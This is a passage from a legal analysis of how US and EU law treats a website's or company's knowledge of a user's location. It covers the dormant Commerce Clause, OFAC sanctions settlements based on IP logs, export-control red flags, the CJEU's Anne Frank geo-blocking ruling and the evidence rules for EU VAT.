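The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts apply it most strictly to state laws that favour local firms over outsiders. A law that treats both alike can also fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Lawyers call this comparison *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 Supreme Court case.

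Aylo relied on *Pike*, but also argued more broadly that Utah was regulating conduct outside its borders. That argument had once been strong. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law against selling milk bought from out-of-state farmers for less than New York's minimum price. Later opinions said that a state could not control commerce that took place wholly elsewhere.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) left little of this. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating them. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* recounts that the Court unanimously rejected this argument. Denning (2023) concludes that extraterritoriality is no longer a branch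 of dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, and Schmitt (2026), in *Rethinking the Scope of State Power*, agrees that the Court eliminated it. Aylo relied on a footnote in *Ross* that still seemed to protect transactions by people with no connection to the state. Judge Barlow rejected the claim that the provision was unconstitutional simply because it had effects beyond Utah.

He accepted the *Pike* argument, finding that the provision placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce because websites can't be certain where every visitor is. Aylo had argued that the benefit was small by comparison. The existing law already required age checks for visitors who appeared to be in Utah, so the new sentence protected only those Utah minors who hid their location.

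The pork producers had also made a *Pike* argument and lost. One difference is that a producer knows where it is sending its pork, so it can keep a separate supply for California and raise the rest of its pigs as before. Aylo can't keep a separate service for Utah unless it knows which visitors are there.

The judge's choice of argument also affects what Utah can do next. Under *Pike*, the burden depends on how much the law demands, so Utah could reduce it by changing a few words. If the legislature required only reasonable efforts to locate visitors, a site could stop after checking the time zone and similar clues, and Utah would have a much better chance of defending the provision. Such a change would have achieved little if the judge had held that Utah may not impose costs on people elsewhere.

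### Can a website follow fifty sets of rules?

Courts began to consider this problem when websites had much less information about their visitors. In 1996 New York made it a crime to send minors sexually explicit material by computer if it was harmful to them. Libraries, booksellers and others challenged the law, and Judge Loretta Preska blocked it in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). She reasoned that a Californian who put an image on a website could not keep New Yorkers out, so he would have to follow New York's law even if he wanted no visitors from there. The law offered a defence to people who had made a reasonable effort to find out a minor's age, but no similar defence to people who had tried to find out a visitor's location.

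Judge Preska also thought that the internet, like the railways, needed national rules, because otherwise states would make conflicting demands of the same website. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* notes that the dormant Commerce Clause once appeared to restrict any state law that created this risk. Several courts followed *Pataki*, including the federal appeals court that covers Utah, in a 1999 case about a similar New Mexico law.

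Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes attacked this reasoning in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001). They argued that the judges had misunderstood both the technology and the law. Websites could already sort visitors to some extent, for instance by asking them to register, and the tools were improving. Offline, states often impose costs on outsiders to prevent harm at home. A manufacturer that sells in fifty states faces fifty sets of product liability rules, and courts don't strike those rules down. For Goldsmith and Sykes, then, much depended on how much it costs a website to find out where its visitors are and treat them differently.

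Washington State's highest court reached a similar result that year in *State v. Heckel*, upholding a law against deceptive commercial email. The law applied only if the sender knew or had reason to know that an address belonged to a Washington resident, so an honest mistake about residence was not a violation.

By 2023 geolocation was routine, and in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued that it had removed most of the old objection. If a social network can tell which users are in Texas, it can apply a Texan rule to them without applying it to anyone else. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog that Volokh founded, describes how courts have used this reasoning in a case about captions that Californian law might require on CNN's online videos, and in a case about Amazon and Kentucky's limits on prices during an emergency. Amazon didn't let its sellers charge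 different prices in different states, so a limit in Kentucky could lower prices everywhere. But that was because of how Amazon had designed its marketplace, which it could change.

One reply is that the CNN and Amazon cases are unusually easy. If CNN wrongly places a viewer in California, the mistake is harmless because she just sees an option for captions. Amazon has a delivery address for every parcel. A free website has no delivery address, and its mistakes are not harmless. Small operators may find it cheaper to leave a state, as Bluesky left Mississippi, than to build a separate service for it. Users must also give up some privacy for a site to locate them more accurately.

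These replies limit Goldsmith and Volokh's argument without refuting it. Geolocation lets a large site treat most visitors according to the state they are in, so *Pataki*'s description of the internet is out of date. But geolocation doesn't let any site do this for every visitor. Unlike most state laws, SB 73 as Judge Barlow read it left no room for even a few mistakes. His decision therefore gives little support to a company that wants to escape state regulation altogether.

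### The case for strict liability

Many laws, including US sanctions law for civil penalties, hold people liable regardless of what they knew. The main economic argument for strict liability is that it gives a company a continuing reason to improve. If a company is liable only for carelessness, it gains nothing from better precautions once a court would call its existing ones reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for every mistake, so it will adopt any tool that costs less than the fines it prevents, and judges don't have to know which tools exist.

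Under strict liability, the state also doesn't have to prove what a company knew, when most of the evidence is on the company's own computers. And companies gain nothing from deliberate ignorance, whereas under a knowledge standard a site could protect itself by never looking at a visitor's time zone.

The earlier example of an invented website shows both the strength of the incentive and its main defect. The site has 1,000 visitors in region U and 99,000 elsewhere. Suppose U fines the site $2,500 for every visitor in U whose age it fails to check, and the site recognises every VPN.

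| Whose ages the site checks | Unchecked visitors in U | Fines | Outsiders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an IP address in U | 200 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Those visitors, and VPN users with U's time zone | 20 | $50,000 | 495 |
| Those visitors, and all VPN users | 0 | $0 | 9,900 |

By looking at time zones, the site saves $450,000 in fines and bothers only 495 outsiders, the kind of improvement that supporters of strict liability want. But the site then has a reason to check all the other VPN users as well. Doing so saves another $50,000 and means checking 9,405 more outsiders, a saving of about $5.30 for each of them. A free site funded by advertising probably earns much less than that from a visitor, so it would gain money even if every one of those people left.

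Now suppose the site fails to recognise one VPN user in ten. Twenty people in U again get through without a check, and the site can reach them only by checking everybody. It would then have to check another 90,090 outsiders, and would save about 55 cents in fines for each of them. On these numbers, Aylo's warning about worldwide checks is plausible.

The calculation assumes that U detects every violation. If it detected only one in a hundred, the expected saving would fall to about 5 cents for each outsider in the first case and half a cent in the second. Many sites would then accept the risk. Aylo's argument was about how to eliminate its liability, but few companies eliminate every legal risk.

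Strict liability pushes the site to check too many people, because the fines cover only one kind of mistake. The site pays a fine when it misses someone in U, but it loses no money when checks take outsiders' time and privacy, unless those people leave. This problem hardly arises with a defective toaster, because the manufacturer can make the product safer without demanding identification from people in other countries.

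Another argument for strict liability also fits the Utah facts poorly. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, as well as to do it more carefully. But Aylo's free sites had already stopped offering adult material to visitors who appeared to be in Utah, and Utah had no reason to discourage them from serving everyone else. The state could answer that Aylo still earns advertising money from Utahns who use VPNs. That might justify making Aylo give up the money, but it doesn't make those visitors any easier to identify.

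The argument about proof is stronger. An investigator in Salt Lake City can turn on a VPN, open a site and record whether it asks for her age. Under strict liability, that is nearly all Utah has to prove. If the law required only reasonable efforts, Utah would also have to show that a careful site would have noticed she was in the state. That would not be very hard, since its lawyers had already listed the clues they expected a site to compare.

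Strict liability causes much less trouble when a company can comply everywhere at little cost, as the furniture shop could by asking for consent on every call.

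## When does the law treat an organisation as having known a location?

Under US sanctions law, a company can be fined for serving someone in a prohibited place even if it made an honest mistake, but the size of the fine depends heavily on what it knew or had reason to know. Sanctions stop American companies from providing most goods and services to people in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these rules. Banks, brokers and cryptocurrency firms have long used software to decide whom they may serve, so OFAC's settlements show how a regulator judges an automated system that overlooks a location.

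Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026) describes this civil liability as strict. In a criminal case, though, a prosecutor must show that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

### How knowledge changes the penalty

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) list eleven factors that affect its response to a violation. They include whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and how aware it was of the conduct. OFAC gives these two the most weight in deciding whether a case is "egregious", which changes the starting amount of the fine.

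Suppose the furniture shop's agent sells $500 of interior design advice online to someone who turns out to be in Tehran. The maximum civil penalty is now $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*. OFAC's formula gives these starting amounts:

| | The shop reports the sale itself | OFAC learns of it another way |
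|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $250 | $1,000 |
| Egregious case | $188,850 | $377,700 |

OFAC then adjusts the amount for other factors, such as the company's size and cooperation. An honest mistake about the customer's location would almost certainly be an ordinary case. If the shop's owner knew the customer was in Tehran and went ahead, the starting amount could be more than 370 times higher.

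OFAC uses "reason to know" more broadly than the Restatement of Torts does. OFAC's meaning includes what the company should have known "with the exercise of reasonable due diligence", which adds a duty of reasonable inquiry. In most of its published cases about customers' locations, though, OFAC has relied on data in the company's own files.

### Location data that nobody used

Between 2015 and 2019, BitGo, a Californian company that provides cryptocurrency wallets, processed 183 transactions for people whose IP addresses placed them in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria. The transactions were worth $9,127.79 in total. BitGo recorded IP addresses at login to keep accounts secure, but didn't check whether any came from sanctioned places. OFAC (2020) concluded that these records gave BitGo reason to know where the users were, and treated that as an aggravating factor.

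Until April 2018, anyone could open a BitGo account with a name and an email address. After that, BitGo asked new users to verify their country but generally accepted their answers. The company paid $98,830, nearly eleven times the value of the transactions. OFAC started at $1,000 per transaction and took off almost half because BitGo was small, had cooperated and had since introduced controls such as IP blocking.

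OFAC's guidelines focus on what a company's managers knew, but its account of the BitGo case doesn't mention any manager who had seen the IP addresses. Records that a computer had stored for another purpose gave the company reason to know where its users were. A deployer therefore takes a risk if it relies on nobody having read its AI agent's logs, although the case doesn't settle whether everything the agent notices counts as the deployer's knowledge.

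OFAC has since reached similar conclusions about other companies.

| Company | Transactions | Value | Settlement | Reported it itself? | Location data the company had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, 2020 | 183 | $9,128 | $98,830 | No | IP addresses at login |
| BitPay, 2021 | 2,102 | About $129,000 | $507,375 | No | Details of its merchants' buyers, including some IP addresses |
| Kraken, 2022 | 826 | $1,680,577 | $362,159 | Yes | IP addresses, but it blocked sanctioned places only at sign-up |
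| Swedbank Latvia, 2023 | 386 | $3,312,120 | $3,430,900 | No | IP addresses from online banking |
| TradeStation, 2026 | 481 | $4,442,645 | $1,110,661 | Yes | IP addresses, which its faulty blocks failed to use |

BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for shops, screened the shops but not their buyers. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, tried to stop people in sanctioned places from opening accounts. This check was useful, but a customer could open an account elsewhere and later trade from Iran.

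A customer of Swedbank Latvia was using online banking from Crimea to send payments through American banks. After one of those banks rejected a payment, Swedbank Latvia asked the customer about location, and the customer falsely said that the payments had nothing to do with Crimea. Swedbank Latvia then sent more of them through a different American bank, even though its own login records contradicted the customer's answer.

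In July 2025 the broker Interactive Brokers agreed to pay $11,832,136, in a settlement that OFAC (2025) said also covered violations unrelated to customers' locations. Willkie (2025), a law firm, reports that the broker had served more than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea, most of whom had said they lived somewhere else. The broker later confirmed their locations from IP addresses and other evidence, which made its earlier reliance on their stated residences hard to defend.

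The cryptocurrency exchange Poloniex had the opposite problem to Kraken's. It introduced sanctions controls but didn't apply them consistently to customers who already had accounts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$7.6 Million Penalty Shows Sanctions Dangers for Emerging Technology Companies* explains that customers' physical and IP addresses gave the company reason to know where they were.

### When the location check breaks

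TradeStation, an online broker, had two systems for blocking customers in sanctioned places. One was a firewall. The other looked up each customer's IP address at login. After TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile app in 2018, the second system looked up the address of the company's own US server instead, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States. In June 2021 an employee switched the firewall off to install an update and forgot to switch it back on.

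TradeStation then missed the failure for nearly a year (OFAC, 2026). It had built a tool that simulated login attempts from sanctioned places, but its internet and cloud providers blocked the attempts before they reached the firewall. The company stopped using the tool and didn't replace it. A separate service had sent daily emails about blocked logins until an employee let the subscription lapse. For more than eight months, nobody in the compliance department acted on the fact that the emails had stopped.

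OFAC counted the missing emails as a warning sign and noted that it had written to TradeStation earlier in 2021 about other faults in the same kind of software. The owner of an automated system can therefore be criticised when the system reports nothing, if a careful owner would have found the lack of reports odd.

All of these cases ended in settlements, so they show OFAC's view of the law more than a court's. OFAC calls the transactions "apparent violations", and no judge examined whether the IP addresses gave the correct location for every customer. A company that believed its data was wrong might still settle to avoid a lawsuit. Crimea is a region within Ukraine's recognised borders, so locating someone there is more like identifying a US state than a country.

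### Goods that pass through another country

Liability is less strict when a company sells to a middleman. Under the US regulations on Iran, a sale to a buyer in a third country is a violation only if the seller knew or had reason to know that the goods were meant for Iran. In these cases, what the seller knew or had reason to know determines whether there was a violation, as well as how large the fine should be.

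Dini Argeo, the Italian subsidiary of the American scale manufacturer Rice Lake, could lawfully supply an Iranian business partner until the United States withdrew a licence in 2018. Dini later filled eight orders worth about $121,527 through a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *OFAC Settlement Highlights Iran Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Subsidiaries of U.S. Companies* reports OFAC's view that Dini knew or had reason to know the goods would end up with the Iranian customer. Rice Lake discovered the sales after a tip, reported them and paid $60,764, half the value of the orders.

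A federal appeals court considered a similar question in *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017). Epsilon, a Californian company, sent 39 shipments of car audio equipment to a distributor in Dubai whose website suggested that it sold in Iran. The court held that OFAC didn't have to prove any of the goods had reached Iran, and upheld its finding on 34 shipments. It sent the other five back because OFAC hadn't properly explained why it discounted evidence that Epsilon expected the distributor to sell those in Dubai. If the furniture shop's dealer in Buffalo advertised delivery to Tehran, the shop could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect its lamps to go there.

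A much larger case in May 2026 concerned where goods came from. The Indian company Adani Enterprises bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who claimed it was Omani and Iraqi, and made 32 payments worth over $192 million through US banks. OFAC (2026) announced a $275 million settlement because Adani should have realised from warning signs that the gas was Iranian.

Mondaq's *Ignoring Red Flags Results In $275M Penalty* notes that none of Adani's documents pointed explicitly to Iran and that none of the parties was on a sanctions list at the time. But third parties had suggested that the gas might be Iranian, and the price and route didn't make sense for gas from elsewhere. OFAC also thought that further checks might have revealed ships manipulating their tracking signals and often changing their names. It found Adani reckless and the case egregious. An AI agent could make the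 same mistake if it checks every form against a list but never considers whether the deal is plausible.

### Red flags in export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology. Only some of its rules depend on what the exporter knows. For example, a product that normally needs no licence may need one if the exporter knows the buyer will use it in a missile programme.

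BIS's regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning others. The definition also applies to the phrase "reason to know", so the phrase is narrower at BIS than at OFAC, which also considers what reasonable due diligence would have revealed.

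Neither agency says what percentage counts as a high probability. In the earlier example of an invented website, a VPN user whose time zone matched region U had a 27% chance of being there. That is probably too low to count as knowledge under BIS's definition, but OFAC might still expect the site to investigate.

BIS's guidance sets out a procedure for applying the definition. An exporter first looks for "red flags", which are circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. For example, a buyer may refuse to say what a product is for, name a freight forwarder as the final destination or choose a strange shipping route. If the exporter finds no red flags, it can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check. If it finds one, it must inquire and then reconsider all the information it has. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the exporter should either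 refrain from the transaction or take the matter to BIS.

An agent could follow this procedure fairly easily. If a customer gives a delivery address in Dubai and nothing looks odd, the agent can accept it. If the customer's IP address is in Iran, the agent should ask where the goods are going and should not proceed on a vague answer. Swedbank Latvia asked the right kind of question but didn't compare the answer with its own records.

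BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them, for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from mentioning the destination. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. The shop would be self-blinding if it told its agent never to ask about destinations because the answers might be inconvenient.

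### Wilful blindness

Courts have a narrower doctrine for people who avoid learning the truth. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent marking, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's fryer, and he found no problem.

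Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew about the infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. A person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it. Knowing of a risk and doing nothing about it is not enough. The evidence against Pentalpha met both conditions.

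The Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, so it can apply outside patent cases. If a broker's manager believed that a group of customers was in Iran and told an engineer to remove the country field from their records, the manager would probably be wilfully blind to their location. In a criminal sanctions case, however, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the manager knew the conduct was unlawful.

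Someone who has never thought about where customers are may be careless but is not wilfully blind. A shop that records its Texas calls without consent because it thinks only one in ten may reach California is not wilfully blind either. One in ten is well short of a high probability, and the shop hasn't done anything to avoid finding out.

### Does the standard reward companies that collect less?

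BitGo's login records gave OFAC evidence both that the transactions had come from sanctioned places and that BitGo had reason to know this. If a competitor had just as many Iranian customers but had never stored IP addresses, OFAC would have found it much harder to prove where those customers were.

Companies that keep more information can also overlook something in it. In October 2026 Extreme Networks, an American networking company, agreed to pay OFAC $1,529,685 for nine sales to a Russian defence manufacturer. Legal 500's *OFAC Settlement, DOJ NPA Highlight Russia Sanctions Risk In Acquisitions* (2026) reports that Extreme's compliance team had reviewed a contract naming the manufacturer but hadn't discovered that its majority owner was a sanctioned company. The case concerned the buyer's identity rather than its location, but overlooking a delivery address in a contract could cause the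 same trouble.

When OFAC was revising its guidelines, one commenter suggested that it stop considering what a company had reason to know. OFAC refused because the change would encourage wilful blindness. The guidelines also distinguish between business arrangements designed to shield a company from knowledge and those that have this effect but serve a legitimate purpose. OFAC should therefore be more lenient with a shop that has always deleted IP addresses after a week to protect its customers' privacy than with one that began deleting them after reading about BitGo. But motives are hard to prove, and nearly any company can say it was protecting privacy.

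OFAC can also penalise a company for lacking controls, even if the company holds little data. It faulted BitGo separately for failing to take due care to keep sanctioned users out. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Bits Too Far* (2021) that gathering location data could be prudent for American firms that handle financial transactions.

Record-keeping rules narrow the advantage further. Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OFAC extended the period for which companies must keep certain records from five to ten years. But a duty to keep transaction records doesn't necessarily require a company to collect every customer's IP address.

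The strongest incentive to collect location data is probably the discount for companies that report their own violations. In the table of settlements, the two companies that did so paid about a quarter of the transactions' value or less, while the other three paid more than the full value. Other factors also affected those amounts, but OFAC's formula accounts for much of the difference. If BitGo had checked its own login records and reported the 183 transactions first, its starting penalty would have been about $4,564 instead of $183,000. TradeStation could count its violations only because it could review the IP addresses behind its trades.

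That incentive works for a company that expects OFAC to find out anyway. A company that collects almost nothing may reasonably expect never to be caught, and OFAC's published settlements can't show how many such companies there are. This weakness matters less for banks and brokers, which have separate duties to identify their customers, than for a small online business that asks only for an email address.

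Privacy law is another reason for companies to be careful about using security logs for sanctions checks. The GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and a US sanctions rule doesn't count as a legal obligation under it. OFAC says it will consider genuine conflicts with foreign law case by case and take into account whether the company applied for a licence. A company can reduce the conflict by looking up the country at each login, refusing logins from sanctioned places and storing only the country and the date.

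## How much effort to establish location has been accepted as enough?

OFAC's published settlements cover cases in which a location check failed, so companies can learn little from them about how good a check has to be. On 9 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, came much closer to answering that question for one kind of website.

### The Anne Frank manuscripts

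The CJEU's *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026) concerned the diary Anne Frank kept in Amsterdam between 1942 and 1944. The Anne Frank Fonds, a fund her father set up in 1963, owns the copyright, which has expired in Belgium and some other EU countries. Parts of the manuscripts remain in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037. According to Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention*, the Netherlands kept its older terms for works published after the author's death, and some passages first appeared in print in 1986.

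In September 2021 the Anne Frank Stichting, which maintains the Anne Frank House, and two scholarly organisations published Anne Frank's manuscripts online. The edition was free and in Dutch, and an association registered in Belgium owned the site's domain name. The site checked each visitor's IP address and refused anyone who appeared to be in a country where the copyright still ran. Visitors with a Belgian IP address saw a list of permitted countries and could click a green box to declare that they were in one of them, or a red box to say that they weren't.

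A reader in Amsterdam could therefore connect through a Belgian VPN server, click the green box and read everything. The Fonds sued, but two Dutch courts refused an interim order because the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands then referred the case to the CJEU.

Under EU law, only the copyright holder may authorise a "communication to the public" of a work. The CJEU had to decide whether the publishers had communicated the manuscripts to the public in the Netherlands. The Dutch court was concerned that if the existence of VPNs were enough to make the publishers liable, hardly anyone could put a work online over the holder's objection while it was still under copyright in even one EU country. But if any block were enough to avoid liability, the court thought the Fonds might be unable to enforce its rights in the Netherlands.

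### How good the block has to be

In paragraph 42, the CJEU held that anyone who publishes a work online must restrict access to it if that person "knows or ought reasonably to have known" that it is in copyright in one EU country and in the public domain in others. The publisher must use "effective technological measures" to admit only visitors from the countries where the work is in the public domain. A publisher who leaves the site open to everyone infringes the copyright. The court's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), mentions only a person who knows of the difference in copyright status, but it isn't binding.

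The knowledge in paragraph 42 is about the copyright, not about where visitors are. A publisher that ought to know that Dutch copyright still applies can't excuse an open website by saying it didn't know where its readers were. But if it has an effective block, it isn't liable for the Dutch readers the block fails to recognise.

The CJEU held that a geo-block can be effective if it is "state of the art" and suitable for keeping out people in the country concerned, even though a VPN can defeat it. The publisher has then not addressed the public in that country, so it hasn't infringed the copyright there. The Dutch court had also asked whether it matters how willing and able people are to get around the block, but the CJEU set no threshold. It held only that the possibility of circumvention is not decisive "in itself and in all circumstances", so a block that nearly everybody evaded might still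 fail.

This follows from the principle of proportionality, which requires a court to consider:

- whether the measure is suitable for preventing unauthorised access and goes no further than necessary;
- whether another measure would protect the copyright holder about as well while interfering less with lawful readers;
- what the alternatives cost and how practical they are;
- how people can get around the measure, given current technology.

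The publishers could have required a username and password, or offered the manuscripts only through something like a library terminal. Either would probably have stopped more Dutch readers. But Belgians would have lost free and open access to a text that is in the public domain there, and the CJEU thought this would upset the balance between the two groups. It also thought that treating every block as useless because VPNs exist would give Dutch copyright an "excessive territorial scope". According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the longest copyright term in any EU country could then have become the effective term everywhere.

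The fines in the earlier region U example were only for visitors the site missed, but under the CJEU's test, the people a block wrongly keeps out also matter. Judge Barlow reasoned similarly when he weighed the burdens on people elsewhere and blocked Utah's location rule. However, he was deciding whether the statute was constitutional, while the CJEU was deciding what the law required of a publisher.

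The Dutch court must still decide whether this block is state of the art, a phrase that the CJEU didn't define. An up-to-date IP database seldom gets the country wrong for an ordinary home connection, so it should stop most Dutch readers who aren't hiding their location. It is harder to say whether a state-of-the-art block must also refuse the VPN addresses that a site can recognise. Refusing them would stop some Dutch readers, but it would also shut out Belgians who use a VPN for security, so the proportionality test could support either answer. The standard also changes over time, so a database that might have been good enough when it was bought in 2021 could be inadequate now if it was never updated.

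The decision may not apply far beyond free publication of works like these. The CJEU repeatedly tied its reasoning to a situation "such as that at issue", in which people in other countries had a strong interest in open access. A casino would find it much harder to argue that a login requirement deprives the public of something valuable.

A publisher also can't blame the VPN company. The CJEU held that the publisher is responsible for the resulting communication if the block proves ineffective. A VPN is a lawful tool, and its provider doesn't give anyone access to the manuscripts merely by carrying the traffic.

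### What a person's own statement is worth

In paragraph 54, the CJEU held that the green-box declaration was not an effective measure because it depended entirely on the visitor's willingness to answer honestly. Only visitors who had already passed the IP check saw the question, and a Dutch reader who had just turned on a VPN to get in was unlikely to click the red box.

A declaration can still catch honest mistakes. Someone in Rotterdam whose employer's VPN sends her traffic through Brussels may not realise that the site has her location wrong until she reads the list of countries. Similarly, according to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, declarations may supplement technical measures but can't replace them.

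The Paris court in the Yahoo! case had given declarations a larger role, as one part of its filter. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because the CJEU was interpreting a phrase in a copyright directive. But a company that relied on a declaration alone would now have a weak defence in a case like the one about the Anne Frank manuscripts.

Other authorities also give a statement more weight when the speaker has no reason to lie or when other evidence supports it. The US export guidance lets an exporter rely on a customer's word until a red flag appears. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, wrote in *Early days Early Insights* (2026) that a user's declared age is not sufficient alone. But eSafety also tells platforms to deactivate the accounts of users who say they are under 16, according to the law firm Corrs' summary, *Under 16 social media ban eSafety Commissioner's regulatory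 guidelines*. These users lose their accounts by giving that age, so a platform has good reason to believe them.

The woman on the phone would also have little reason to lie if the furniture shop's agent asked where she was. But none of these authorities dealt with recorded calls, and a state with a strict-liability recording law could still hold the shop liable if her answer was false.

### Google and the right to be forgotten

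The CJEU had already accepted less than perfect blocking in a case about search results. In 2014 it held that people in the EU can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names. In 2015 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries, so a user in Paris could still find them on google.com.

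Google later offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in the country where the person concerned lived, whichever version of the search engine they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires a search engine to remove links from its versions for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Where necessary, the search engine must also take measures that "prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in those countries from reaching the links through a search for the name. The CJEU left a French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough.

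"Seriously discourage" is a modest standard, but removing a link leaves the page up and at most makes the information harder to find. A landlord who searches a tenant's name out of curiosity will probably stop after the first few results, so a block that takes some effort to evade may give the tenant most of the protection she wants.

Google's offer also fell short because it would have hidden the links only in the person's own country, whereas the CJEU held that removal should in principle cover the whole EU. Even a perfect block on French addresses would have left the links visible in Belgium. The court added that national authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information, in which case Google would not need to locate anyone.

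### A block that employees removed

A company can also have a working geo-block and not use it. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided *Spanski Enterprises, Inc. v. Telewizja Polska, S.A.*, a case about Poland's national broadcaster, TV Polska, which offered programmes on its website. A Canadian company, Spanski, had the exclusive right to show some of them in North and South America.

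TV Polska had two safeguards, either of which was enough to block an episode. Its technicians could create video files that were blocked in certain countries, and its editors could set territorial limits for each episode in a separate system. The editors' system defaulted to "minus America", so an episode stayed unavailable in the Americas unless somebody changed the setting.

In late 2011 Spanski's lawyers found that they could watch some of the programmes in New York. The trial court found no evidence that the blocking system had failed. It concluded that employees had removed the default limit from 51 episodes and made unblocked files of them, and that TV Polska had later altered its work logs to hide this. The court awarded $60,000 an episode, or $3,060,000 in all. The maximum would have been $30,000 an episode if the court had not found the infringement wilful.

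TV Polska argued that it had acted only in Poland. The appeals court disagreed because the infringing performances took place on screens in the United States. Trimble (2018) argues in *D.C. Circuit Makes Geoblocking De Facto Mandatory for Copyright Law Purposes* that foreign websites must now in practice use geo-blocking to avoid liability under US copyright law.

The court declined to decide whether geo-blocking would be enough. TV Polska had warned that, because copyright infringement doesn't require intent, a foreign site could be liable even if it conscientiously blocked Americans and one of them got around the block. The judges said such a site might have other defences, for instance that it hadn't caused the American viewing in the legal sense, or that US courts had no power over it. The CJEU gave European publishers a much firmer answer eight years later.

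### Two pieces of evidence for value-added tax

A publisher in Belgium has to work out for itself what "state of the art" means, whereas EU value-added tax (VAT) law gives sellers of digital services a list. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1042/2013* (2013) states that, from January 2015, these sellers must charge VAT at the rate of the country where a consumer is established, has a permanent address or usually resides. The connecting fact is therefore much closer to residence than to the customer's location at the time of purchase.

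*Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011) lists evidence that a seller can use to establish where a customer is. It includes the customer's billing address, her bank details, the IP address of her device or another method of geolocation, the country code on her phone's SIM card, and other commercially relevant information. Some services have their own rule. For example, a customer who watches television through a decoder is normally presumed to live where the decoder is.

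For many other digital services, the seller may presume that a customer lives in a country if there are "two items of non-contradictory evidence" for it, according to the text of Article 24b reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service. Suppose the furniture shop's agent sells a downloadable design course for €100 before tax. The customer enters a billing address in Munich, but her IP address is in Budapest. VAT would be €19 in Germany and €27 in Hungary. Because the billing address and IP address contradict each other, the agent checks which country her bank is in.

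| Billing address | IP address | Bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Hungary | Not yet known | No presumption; the agent needs more evidence |
| Germany | Hungary | Germany | Germany, €19 |
| Germany | Hungary | Hungary | Hungary, €27 |
| Germany | Hungary | Austria | No presumption; the agent needs a fourth item |

In the second row, the agent can ignore the Hungarian IP address. Avalara's *Location of customer MOSS 2015*, a guide from a tax software company, says that two matching items of evidence are enough even if the seller finds a third that contradicts them. Avalara reported that many sellers planned to collect three items from the start, because a conflict between two could block the sale.

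If the customer is a German on holiday in Budapest, the second row is right, because she still lives in Munich. If she moved to Budapest last year and kept her German bank account and old billing address, it is wrong, but the shop may still rely on the presumption. Her bank and billing address count as two items, but they are wrong for the same reason, so the second adds little evidence.

An agent that collected a fourth item might find two items pointing to each country. The list doesn't rank the evidence, so a dishonest seller could choose whichever pair gave the lower rate. The regulation limits such choices by letting a tax authority set a presumption aside if there are signs that the seller misused or abused it.

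In a 2017 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Council acknowledged that finding two matching items was "extremely burdensome" in some circumstances. Small businesses established in the EU, with no more than €100,000 a year in such sales, now need only one item. It must come from someone involved in the sale other than the seller or the customer, such as a payment provider, so a customer's unsupported statement is not enough. The shop in New York can't use this exception.

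A fixed rule works fairly well for tax because each mistake is small. If the shop wrongly treats the customer in Budapest as being in Germany, she pays €8 less and the tax goes to the wrong government. Some errors in the other direction will partly offset this loss. Anyone would be more reluctant to accept two matching addresses as proof that a child lived outside a country whose law protects her.

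### Australia's reasonable steps

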